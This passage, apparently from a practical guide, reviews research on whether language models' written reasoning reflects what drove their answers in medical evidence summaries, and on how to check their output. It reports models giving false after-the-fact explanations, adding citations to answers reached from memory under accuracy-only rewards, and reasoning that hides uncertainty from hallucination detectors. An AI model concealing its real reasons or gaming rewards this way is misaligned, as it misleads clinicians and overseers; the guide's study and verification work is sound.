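Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes answered ordinary questions by taking a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used experiments on everyday prompts to find traces that omitted important parts of the model's decision. Such cases are harder to count than failures to mention a hint, because researchers don't know in advance which influence to look for.

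### Cutting or changing the trace

The other family of tests leaves the question alone and edits the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced several of these tests in 2023, and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses four:

| Test | What the researcher does | Result that suggests the stated reasons matter |
|---|---|---|
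| Early answering | Cuts the trace short and asks for the answer | The answer differs from the one after the full trace |
| Added mistake | Puts an error into one step and lets the model continue | The answer changes to fit the error |
| Filler | Replaces the trace with meaningless text | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the trace without changing its meaning | The answer stays the same |

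Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or added errors to it, and found that the models could still reach the right answer. This suggests that the answers did not always depend on the written reasoning.

The added-mistake test is hard to interpret for evidence summaries. Suppose someone edits the model's table so that trial B appears to show 2.4 fewer migraine days, then asks for the conclusion. If the model still concludes that trial B was inconclusive, it may have ignored its table, or it may have gone back to the report and corrected the error. A reviewer would want the model to correct the error, but both behaviours would count as signs of unfaithful reasoning in this test. Removing the trial reports first would separate the two explanations, but would also make the task less realistic.

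The tests also pick out different traces. When the researchers trained models to be more faithful, they listed the 20 cases that improved most on a measure of reliance on knowledge stored in the model. Only one to three of those cases were also in the top 20 for each of the four tests above. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a trace would pass another.

Sometimes the trace affects the output, but the model's later explanation is false. In two examples from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hostile reason for excluding Einstein into the reasoning of the DeepSeek-R1 model. The model then left Einstein off its lists. When they asked about the omission, it gave inoffensive reasons, such as a focus on the 20th century in one case, and never mentioned the inserted one. Asking a model why it reached a conclusion about the migraine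 drug likewise produces new text that needs as much checking as the conclusion.

### Removing facts from medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the facts models cited affected their answers. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and quoted a phrase from the question in each one. The researchers then replaced one quoted phrase at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these replacements changed the answer.

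They also report that removing a phrase helped more often than it harmed, but this depends on how they counted. They calculated the harm as a share of the questions a model had first got right, and the help as a share of those it had first got wrong. ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. If *d* is the share of right answers that a removal spoils and *r* is the share of wrong answers that it fixes, their results for ChatGPT-5 give

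$$r - d = 0.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.92\,d - 0.08\,r \approx 0.02,$$

so *d* is about 5% and *r* about 33%. In 100 questions, that means roughly five answers lost and three gained. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, as one would expect if the cited facts had some influence.

The 10% figure is also hard to interpret. A patient description often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the model's answer even if the model used them all. If the migraine reports included a second large trial with the same result as trial A, a sensible reviewer would reach the same conclusion after losing either one.

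Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Like the three-step prompt, theirs asked for reasoning, followed by key factors, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Removing a cited concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The answer changed less often when it was originally right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), and less often for models and questions with more consistent answers. They conclude that neither accuracy nor consistency shows that an explanation is faithful.

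That conclusion is reasonable, but random variation could explain part of the pattern. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, changed its answer after 28% of the removals. When asked the unaltered questions ten times each, it differed from its usual answer about 27% of the time. For this model, removing a concept may have had little effect beyond asking again. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B changed its answer after 33% of the removals but only about 8% of the time when the questions were unaltered, which is better evidence that its cited concepts mattered. Wrong answers and answers to hard questions also tend to be less stable, so they would change more often after any edit.

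Matton and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking each version of a question 50 times. For the medical questions, they removed one fact *m* at a time from the question *x* and measured how far the distribution of answers *Y* shifted:

$$\text{effect}(m) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{-m}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

A fact's effect is zero if the model chooses each answer as often as before, and it grows as the two answer distributions differ more. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often the explanations imply that each fact mattered. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations emphasise facts in line with their actual influence.

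On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The estimates are imprecise, with a 90% interval for Claude from 0.01 to 0.59, but they suggest that the explanations were partly informative. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect (0.07).

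All three studies used multiple-choice exam questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning and notes that Afolabi and colleagues did not test free text. The results are good evidence that a fact the model cites may not have affected its answer, but they can't show how often this happens in a summary of trials.

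### Answering from memory, then citing evidence

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) is the closest match to the drug-class example. It trained a small model to search medical sources, summarize the evidence with citations, and answer a question. When the model was rewarded only for right answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that were uncited or unsupported by their cited source rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

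Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text. The model's accuracy fell by only 5 points, so it could answer most of the questions from memory and was adding citations to answers it would have given anyway. A version rewarded for a right answer only when its citations supported its claims lost 17 points, and it made far fewer unsupported or uncited claims (4.7%). Chen and colleagues note that their reward can enforce source support but can't guarantee that the evidence influenced the decision.

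Models can easily answer exam questions from memory, because the answers are established medical knowledge. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to a systematic review and got a more reassuring result. They replaced the real treatment in 203 MedEvidence questions and their accompanying trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. The nine models mostly reached the conclusion that the trial results supported, whatever the treatment was called. Chain-of-thought prompting made no meaningful difference.

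So a model given the trial reports may well use them, even when they conflict with what it learned in training. But the researchers changed the names of the treatments and not the results, so they did not test whether a model would accept that a familiar, effective drug had failed. Readiness to follow the evidence also carries a risk. When the "treatment" was a poison, up to 80% of the responses showed no sign of recognising a problem.

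In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited papers about language technology, changing one fact in each so that the paper supported a different answer, then asked the same question again. A small Qwen model kept its old answer on 20.1% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The team then trained it further, with a larger model correcting its responses. Its accuracy on the original papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, but that share of old answers also rose, to 35.8%.

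The increase was about 5 percentage points for questions where the model's preference for the original answer before it was given the paper was weakest, and about 20 points where it was strongest. If larger models behave similarly, the risk is greatest for well-known drugs, and a model that scores better on ordinary questions isn't necessarily relying more on the documents.

### Reversing a trial result

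Readers can use the same edit to test their own prompt. For the migraine trials, they change trial A's main result from "1.8 fewer migraine days" to "1.8 more migraine days" throughout the report, including the abstract, tables and discussion. They keep the question, the other two reports and the order of the reports the same. Order matters, since *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) found that swapping the positions of correct and contradictory documents changed models' answers to biomedical questions.

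Xu and colleagues also used reworded and deleted versions as controls. The idea for the made-up name in the last row below comes from Mo and colleagues.

| Version of trial A | What the conclusion should be |
|---|---|
| Original | The drug reduces migraine days, by about 1.4 a month in trials A and B combined |
| Same result in different words | The same |
| Result reversed | The drug seems to increase migraine days, by about 1.2 a month combined (0.4 to 1.9), though trials A and B conflict |
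| Result deleted | Trial B alone can't distinguish a benefit from no effect |
| Result reversed, and a made-up drug name in all three reports | The same as for the reversed result |

Each version needs a new conversation and several runs. The reader can then compare the table that the model writes in step 1 with its conclusion:

| Table for the reversed trial | Conclusion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
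| 1.8 more days | The drug seems to increase migraine days | The conclusion followed the report |
| 1.8 more days | The drug reduces migraine days | The model copied the result but did not use it |
| 1.8 fewer days | The drug reduces migraine days | The model misread the report or replaced its result with an expected one |

If the model gets the reversed version wrong under the drug's real name but right under the made-up name, its memory of the drug is probably the cause. A model still passes if it reports the increase and adds, as a careful reviewer would, that the result conflicts with earlier research on the drug class.

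A model that follows one reversal may not follow every other. If a reader tries 20 different reversals and the model follows them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the audit of 50 abstracts. Passing also doesn't show that the list of limitations affected the conclusion. To test that, the reader could change a limitation in the reports, for example by making the patients in all three trials 18 to 80 years old. The conclusion should then no longer be restricted to adults aged 18 to 50.

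Readers should make these edits themselves rather than ask the model what would change its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to make a small, plausible change to a patient case that would shift the answer to a specified alternative. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid, and the most common failure was a change that did not shift the answer.

The check tests whether the model uses the evidence, so it can't show whether the model would notice bad evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same weight as sources with valid ones, whether or not they reasoned first. The edited reports need a label in the file name so that nobody mistakes one for a real trial report.

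### What the steps are still good for

Written reasoning is more likely to matter when the model can't easily reach the answer without it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) shows this with small models trained to work out expressions such as (*a* − *b*) × *c* in two steps, using remainders after division by 38. If *c* is 0, the answer is 0 and the subtraction is unnecessary. The models skipped the written step more often on problems with such shortcuts. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also reports that task difficulty affects how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer.

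A model may be able to answer "Does this drug class work?" from its training data, without using its written reasoning. If it is asked for the combined result of two new trials, it has no usual answer to repeat and must calculate one from the four limits of the trials' confidence intervals. Asking for the combined estimate before the conclusion therefore makes the written steps more likely to determine the answer.

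A trace can also help a reader find errors even if it isn't a true account of how the model reached its answer. If the model writes that trial B "showed a clear reduction" when it did not, that sentence is wrong whether or not it influenced the conclusion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* similarly argues that explanations in radiology can help physicians verify a suggested diagnosis.

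Models can do some of this checking, though with many false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues had models review their own solutions in separate conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed one, but also in 40 of the other 56. A Qwen model caught only 3 of 10 confirmed cases. People can use the flags to choose which steps to check first, but a trace with no flags may still be unfaithful.

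Most of step 1 is still useful, because a reader can check the copied sentences against the trial reports however the model produced the table. The list of limitations in step 2 is still useful as a set of points to check, but it does not show that the model weighed those limitations before reaching its conclusion.

In step 3, the labels "stated", "inferred" and "not found" remain useful when they come with a copied passage. The one-sentence explanation of a confidence score in the original sample prompt is not useful, because a reader can't tell whether it describes what produced the number. Stated evidence grades have a similar weakness. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims, and their stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical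 method recovered the actual grades moderately well from the same models' internal states, with a median AUROC of 0.72.

The recoverable signal came largely from the wording of the claims, so it doesn't mean that the models understood the evidence. They were given only the claims, not the studies, and might do better with trial reports. Until someone tests that, a reviewer should choose the grade, as in the revised step 3.

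## How written reasoning hides errors from detectors and readers

A reviewer with several hundred summaries to check may start by running a program that flags likely hallucinations. Many of these programs look for signs that the model was unsure. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that step-by-step reasoning often weakens those signs, even though it makes many answers more accurate.

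### Better answers and weaker warning signs

The first experiment used three sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA (1,221 questions), ARC-Challenge (1,172 science questions) and MMLU (14,042 questions on academic and professional subjects). Small open-weight models answered each question directly and again after writing out their reasoning. The researchers recorded the probability the models gave each option and used AUROC to measure how well those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

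| Model and questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step by step | AUROC, direct | AUROC, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.860 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0.798 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.718 | 0.642 |

The models got more questions right, but their probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

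The likely reason is that a model that has just argued for an answer will give that answer a high probability, right or wrong. If *x* is the question, *r* a reasoning trace and *a* an answer, the overall chance of the answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose someone asks a model whether trial B of the migraine drug showed a clear reduction. As hypothetical figures, 60% of the traces the model might write support "yes" and 40% support "no", and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer its trace supports. Across all traces, the probability of "yes" is about 0.60, which would be a useful warning. But a detector that reads the final probability in a single response gets 0.99. The uncertainty is now in which trace the model writes, and only repeated runs would reveal it.

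If reasoning mostly corrects the errors the model was least sure about, the remaining errors would be the ones that were always hard to spot, which could explain part of the fall in AUROC. This probably isn't the whole explanation. When Cheng and colleagues looked separately at the ARC-Challenge questions that the DeepSeek model got wrong after reasoning, the probabilities of those wrong answers had shifted upwards and looked much like the probabilities for all answers.

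### Which detectors held up

In the main experiment, four models wrote free-text answers to three sets of factual questions and summarised news articles. The largest model was Llama 3.1 70B. Cheng and colleagues tried three prompts that ask for steps, two automatic ways of deciding whether an answer was right, and eight detectors from three broad families:

- Agreement: the detector compares several answers to the same question.
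- Internal signals: it uses token probabilities or the model's internal activity.
- Self-evaluation: it asks the model to judge its own answer.

Two of the eight detectors combine families. The table adds up the published results for each one.

| Detector | What it measures | Settings in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | How the model spreads its attention across the text | 41 of 96 |
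| EigenScore | Agreement between answers, measured from internal activity | 48 of 96 |
| Hidden score | Internal activity during one answer | 53 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Whether repeated answers contradict the first | 56 of 96 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the answer's tokens were | 64 of 96 |
| Sharpness | How concentrated the internal activity is | 68 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | Whether the model judges that repeated answers support the first | 68 of 96 |
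| Verbalized certainty | The confidence the model states | 42 of 54 |

Cheng and colleagues report that AUROC fell in 440 of 768 settings, or 57%. Their tables omit stated confidence for the DeepSeek model and for news summaries, so the share among published results is about 61%. In the remaining settings, roughly four in ten, detection held steady or improved.

One wrong answer shows why stated confidence did so badly. Asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film, a model wrote that it was relying on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The agreement methods still had some disagreement to detect, since the right film appeared in 3 of 15 repeated answers in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

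Cheng and colleagues conclude that agreement methods are the most robust, but by their own counts the attention score fell least often, followed by EigenScore. The attention score also started from a lower AUROC. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and with answers judged by their wording, its AUROC rose from 0.578 to 0.621 under the basic step-by-step prompt. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt fell from 0.845 to 0.764 and was still clearly better. Someone choosing a detector should compare AUROCs on step-by-step output and ignore how far each one has fallen.

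### News summaries

The news test, which used CNN and Daily Mail articles, is the closest to evidence synthesis. Reasoning barely changed the quality of the summaries. With Llama 3.1 8B, the basic step-by-step prompt raised the score for matching wording from 22.1 to 23.3 and lowered the score for matching meaning from 91.8 to 91.1.

Even without chain-of-thought prompting, the detectors were weak on these summaries, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.71. Prompting for steps lowered AUROC in 109 of 168 settings. The attention score was the most robust overall, but its AUROC fell in all 12 settings where summaries were judged by their wording.

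These results depend on a rough definition of hallucination. A summary was counted as hallucinated if it matched a reference summary too poorly, a test with the same weakness as the word-overlap scores described earlier. This may partly explain why the detectors did so badly. The team also couldn't test commercial models, because several detectors need access to a model's internal activity.

None of the eight detectors compares a summary with its source, so the results don't weaken the case for checking each sentence against the trial reports. That check doesn't depend on how confident the model was.

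### When fewer errors are a worse bargain

A reviewer who relies on a detector should care about the errors that get past it. If a model makes *e* errors per 100 claims and the detector catches a share *d* of them, the number left is *e*(1 − *d*). With invented figures:

| Prompt | Errors per 100 claims | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Step by step | 7 | 40% | 4.2 |

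The second prompt produces fewer errors, but slightly more of them reach the reader. In this example, the steps are worth having only if the detector still catches at least 43% of the errors.

The real figures for multiple-choice questions look much better than this. On MMLU, reasoning steps reduced Llama 3.1 8B's errors from 19.2 to 8.4 per 100 questions. If the probabilities behave roughly like scores from two normal distributions, the fall in AUROC would cut the share of errors caught from 60% to about 53% at the same false-alarm rate. Undetected errors would still fall from 7.7 to about 4.0 per 100 questions, so the steps would remain clearly useful.

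Summaries are more worrying because the reasoning steps may not reduce errors much. If errors stayed at 10 per 100 and the share caught fell from 60% to 53%, uncaught errors would rise from 4.0 to 4.7 per 100. To find out which case applies, a reviewer has to measure both the error rate and the share caught on their own material.

### Following an error through a long trace

Another approach is to check for errors while the model is still reasoning. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) treated each sentence of a reasoning trace as a step. They asked whether the step introduces something false or unsupported, and whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong by that point. The two answers often differ, because a model can make a mistake and then correct it, or build several sensible-looking steps on one bad premise.

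Claude 4.5 labeled more than 200,000 steps in over 10,000 traces, and people reviewed a sample. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the labels for three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

For single steps, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.93. For judging the whole trace at its end, the results varied more:

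| Model | AUROC at the end of the trace | Accuracy | Final answers labelled as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.92 | 87.5% | 48.3% |

The last column matters because a program that flagged every Llama trace would be right about 73% of the time. The probe's 78.0% is only a modest improvement on that, but the result for the DeepSeek model is much more impressive.

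The probes caught only 31% to 34% of the faulty steps in the first third of Llama's traces, compared with over 80% in the last third. Early warnings would be the most useful, because an early mistake can affect more of the trace. The signal for the whole trace also rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps, so it could stay high after the model had fixed its mistake.

This method requires access to the model's internal activity at every step, which is possible with an open-weight model but not through a chat website or an ordinary commercial interface. Lu and colleagues trained and tested the probes on multi-step questions, so a reviewer would first have to check whether the probes work on evidence summaries.

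### Whether doctors notice false output

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half the abstracts made accurate claims and half made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones.

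The doctors also gave true and false abstracts similar ratings for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. Yesil writes that they accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones, which is a little overstated. The odds of acting on a true abstract were 2.55 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 6.73. Like trial B, the study was too small to show whether the doctors had a useful ability to tell true from false or none at all. Still, it is alarming that they were willing to act on 23 out of 40 false abstracts, even if they might be more careful with a real patient. All the false claims came with explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations made them more convincing.

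Less experienced clinicians may miss even more. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports a study of simulated patient encounters in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of GPT-4o's hallucinations. Thirteen per cent caught none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted the model. According to Ashoo, the group exposed to errors scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 90% for the other group.

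Ashoo takes this to mean that the training made no difference. But everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can only show that the course wasn't enough. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

### When explanations mislead and when they help

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare advice that includes one with the same advice without it, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI system was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also got a written explanation from a language model, a heat map of the image or a set of similar images.

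| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This helped overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. By a rough calculation from the table, the explanation would no longer improve on the plain prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Accuracy could easily be that low among claims that the detector has passed and the reader finds surprising.

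The explanations rarely contained made-up visual signs and more often cited a real criterion that the image only partly met. In one case the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A summary can mislead in the same way if it cites trial B accurately and correctly describes the result as "consistent with a benefit" but omits that it is also consistent with no effect.

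Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph. The AI helped these physicians overall, and written explanations did not make them more vulnerable to its errors, although they had done so for the public. Even the plainest format included stated confidence, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

Medical students may be closer to the public than to physicians. In a randomised trial of 111 medical students, misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

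The best result for step-by-step explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. Those given a chain-of-thought explanation from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI help (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

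Some of this gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases with chain-of-thought prompting and 15 with the plain prompt. On the cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong, the chain-of-thought explanations had no significant effect. However, that comparison leaves out many of the cases where help matters most. An analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured chain of thought.

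The study suggests that explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes, but its figures on wrong diagnoses give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists repeated the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with chain of thought (based on only four cases) and 30.6% with the plain output. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they repeated the wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. These results suggest that a long explanation doesn't necessarily make experts more gullible, and that a list of alternatives doesn't automatically make them more sceptical.

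*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that explanations also improved diagnoses in an eye-tracking study. In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, though the added trust helps only when the system is right.

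Expertise could explain much of the difference between these studies. A radiologist can check an explanation against the scan and years of experience, while most of the public has little to check it against. The same is probably true of someone who reads a summary of the migraine trials without opening the reports, even if they are a doctor. But this is a guess, since all of these explanation studies involved diagnosis. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM or Human?* that little is known about how readers perceive research summaries written by language models.

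In the dermatology experiments, both the public and the physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. A reviewer can guard against this by looking at the intervals from trials A and B and writing down a provisional conclusion before reading the model's.

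## Checking the output and testing the prompt on your own material

Four checks let a reader find errors in a summary by comparing it with the trial reports, without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, so that programs remove the simplest errors before a person starts reading. Self-critique isn't one of the four, because it relies on the judgement of the model that wrote the summary.

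Applied to the bad migraine summary, the checks would work like this:

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match every citation to the list of supplied trials | The invented trial, which has no trial letter | The false claim about trial B, which exists |
| Trace every number to a field in the reports | The figure of 412 patients | "A clear reduction", which contains no number |
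| Compare each claim with its passage | The false claim about trial B and the overgeneralisation | The liver events, which the summary never mentions |
| Have a person read the reports, then the summary | The liver events | Whatever the reader finds plausible or is too tired to check |

### Matching citations

Spencer's neuroscience pipeline matched citations in two stages. A program converted each cited title to lowercase, removed its punctuation, and looked for it among the titles the model had received. If that failed, the program accepted any title more than 85% similar. The 3.6% of citations mentioned earlier failed both tests.

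Neither test detects a misreported paper, as Spencer acknowledges. A loose match can also accept the wrong paper, because the titles of two trials of the same drug may differ only in whether they say "episodic" or "chronic". Asking for a trial letter or PubMed identifier avoids this problem.

To look for misreported papers, two people labelled the evidence in 200 abstracts without seeing the model's labels. Spencer measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people agreed closely (0.82 to 0.95, depending on the type of evidence), but the model's agreement with them was only 0.56. It rose to 0.74 after Spencer revised the prompt. If the 0.74 comes from the same 200 abstracts that guided the revisions, it is probably a little too high. The pipeline invented few citations but still had a substantial problem reporting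 what the papers showed.

### Tracing numbers

The next check extracts every number from the summary and looks for it in the source. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a similar filter in MedROAD V3, which estimates the risk that a heart patient in intensive care will deteriorate. When the risk is high, Anthropic's Claude writes a three-sentence alert, and the filter discards it if fewer than 90% of its numbers match a value in the prompt. Another check looks for formatting errors and for words that describe the patient's demographic group.

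In a test on 180 alerts, the two checks rejected seven, all wrongly. Four contained the phrase "white blood cell count", and the program treated "white" as a description of the patient. The other three contained "within the next 12 h", the period the risk score covers, but 12 was not on the list of permitted values.

Boulanger fixed both faults and acknowledges that the test does not show that the filter can catch real errors. The alerts may have contained no invented numbers, or the filter may have missed some. Clinicians would have had to read the alerts to find out.

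A number can also be right while the words around it are wrong. Because of a fault, MedROAD's software described every change in a measurement as "rising", even when a patient's troponin, a marker of heart damage, was falling. The filter could not detect this because it compares only numbers. It would also pass a summary that said patients on the migraine drug had 1.8 *more* migraine days.

Three choices make number tracing more useful for evidence summaries:

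- Match each number to a field, not just to the text. The report of trial B contains the number 60, so a plain search would accept "60% of patients improved". A check that knows 60 is the number of patients would not.
- Flag every unmatched number. A 90% threshold lets through one invented figure in ten, and that figure could be the number of liver events.
- Keep a separate list of calculated values, such as the combined estimate of 1.4 fewer migraine days, with the calculation beside each one.

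Sometimes it is better to stop the model from writing the numbers at all. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the notes that nurses in three Taiwanese hospitals pass on at the end of a shift. In early tests, the model sometimes added an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The team told it not to introduce new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so the system now displays vital signs directly from the record. The model still drafts most of the other sections, including laboratory results and summaries of radiology reports.

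A reviewer can do the same with the migraine trials. Once someone has checked the table from step 1, a program can copy the intervals into the final summary, so the model doesn't have to retype them.

### Comparing claims with passages

For this check, a person or program splits the summary into individual claims and finds the source passage relevant to each. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. The judge should see the claim and the source but not the reasoning trace, which might sway the judge.

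VeriFact, a system from Stanford University, applies this method to clinical notes. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), it extracts relevant information from a patient's health record and uses a language model to judge whether each statement in a note agrees with that information.

A model acting as judge will also make mistakes, and they matter more when most claims are supported. Suppose that 72 of 1,200 claims are unsupported, and that the judge catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the supported claims. It will flag about 58 unsupported claims and 56 supported ones, and miss about 14 unsupported claims. The flagged claims are worth checking, since just over half are unsupported, but deleting them all automatically would remove almost as many supported claims as unsupported ones.

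In agentic checking, the checking model has tools, such as a document search or a calculator, and decides what to look up next. This suits long reports, where the passage about liver events might be in a table that the first search missed. It also adds steps that can go wrong. For example, the model may report "not found" only because it searched for the wrong words. The system should therefore save each search and passage for a person to inspect.

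### Human review

A person should note the main results and serious harms in the reports before reading the summary. Of the four checks, only this one is likely to reveal an omission.

Human review takes time even when the model is accurate. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI was highly accurate, but clinicians still had to check everything because they were professionally responsible for the result. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox" and argues for tools that let clinicians check selectively without giving up that responsibility.

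In routine use at the Taiwanese hospitals, nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. We can't infer an error rate from this, because Chen and colleagues did not record whether nurses were correcting mistakes, adding information or adjusting the style. They also did not formally evaluate accuracy.

Average time per patient was still shorter than before, at 1.2 to 2.5 minutes compared with 3.5 to 4.3, although the earlier figures cover only one month. Nurses spent most of that time reviewing and correcting the draft. Part of the saving could come from nurses reading drafts too quickly. The studies of doctors described earlier suggest that approval by a qualified person is weak evidence that a text contains no errors.

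### Measured effects of outside information

Outside information can also help before or while the model writes. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, compared four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that patients might ask after surgery. One version received only the question. The others used retrieval, fine-tuning (further training, here on 450 sample questions and answers) or both. Three clinical experts rated the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

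| Version | Correct answers to 120 relevant questions | Hallucination rating (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 85.0% | 2.3 | 562 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.8% | 1.3 | 105 |
| Retrieval | 91.7% | 1.4 | 113 |
| Both | 96.7% | 1.2 | 145 |

On the relevant questions, only the combination did significantly better than the plain version. The published odds ratio implies that supplying retrieved documents corrected 16 wrong answers but made 8 correct answers wrong.

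Prabha and colleagues also report a much larger gain in overall accuracy, from 68% to 97.3%. Overall accuracy includes 30 questions unrelated to surgery, which the models were supposed to decline. The plain version answered all 30, but nobody had told it to decline anything. The team acknowledges that this makes the comparison unfair, and it's an easy mistake to repeat when testing a prompt.

Each hallucination rating applies to a whole answer, and the plain answers were about four to five times as long as the others, which gave them more room for unsupported statements. So the share of unsupported claims may have fallen much less than the ratings suggest.

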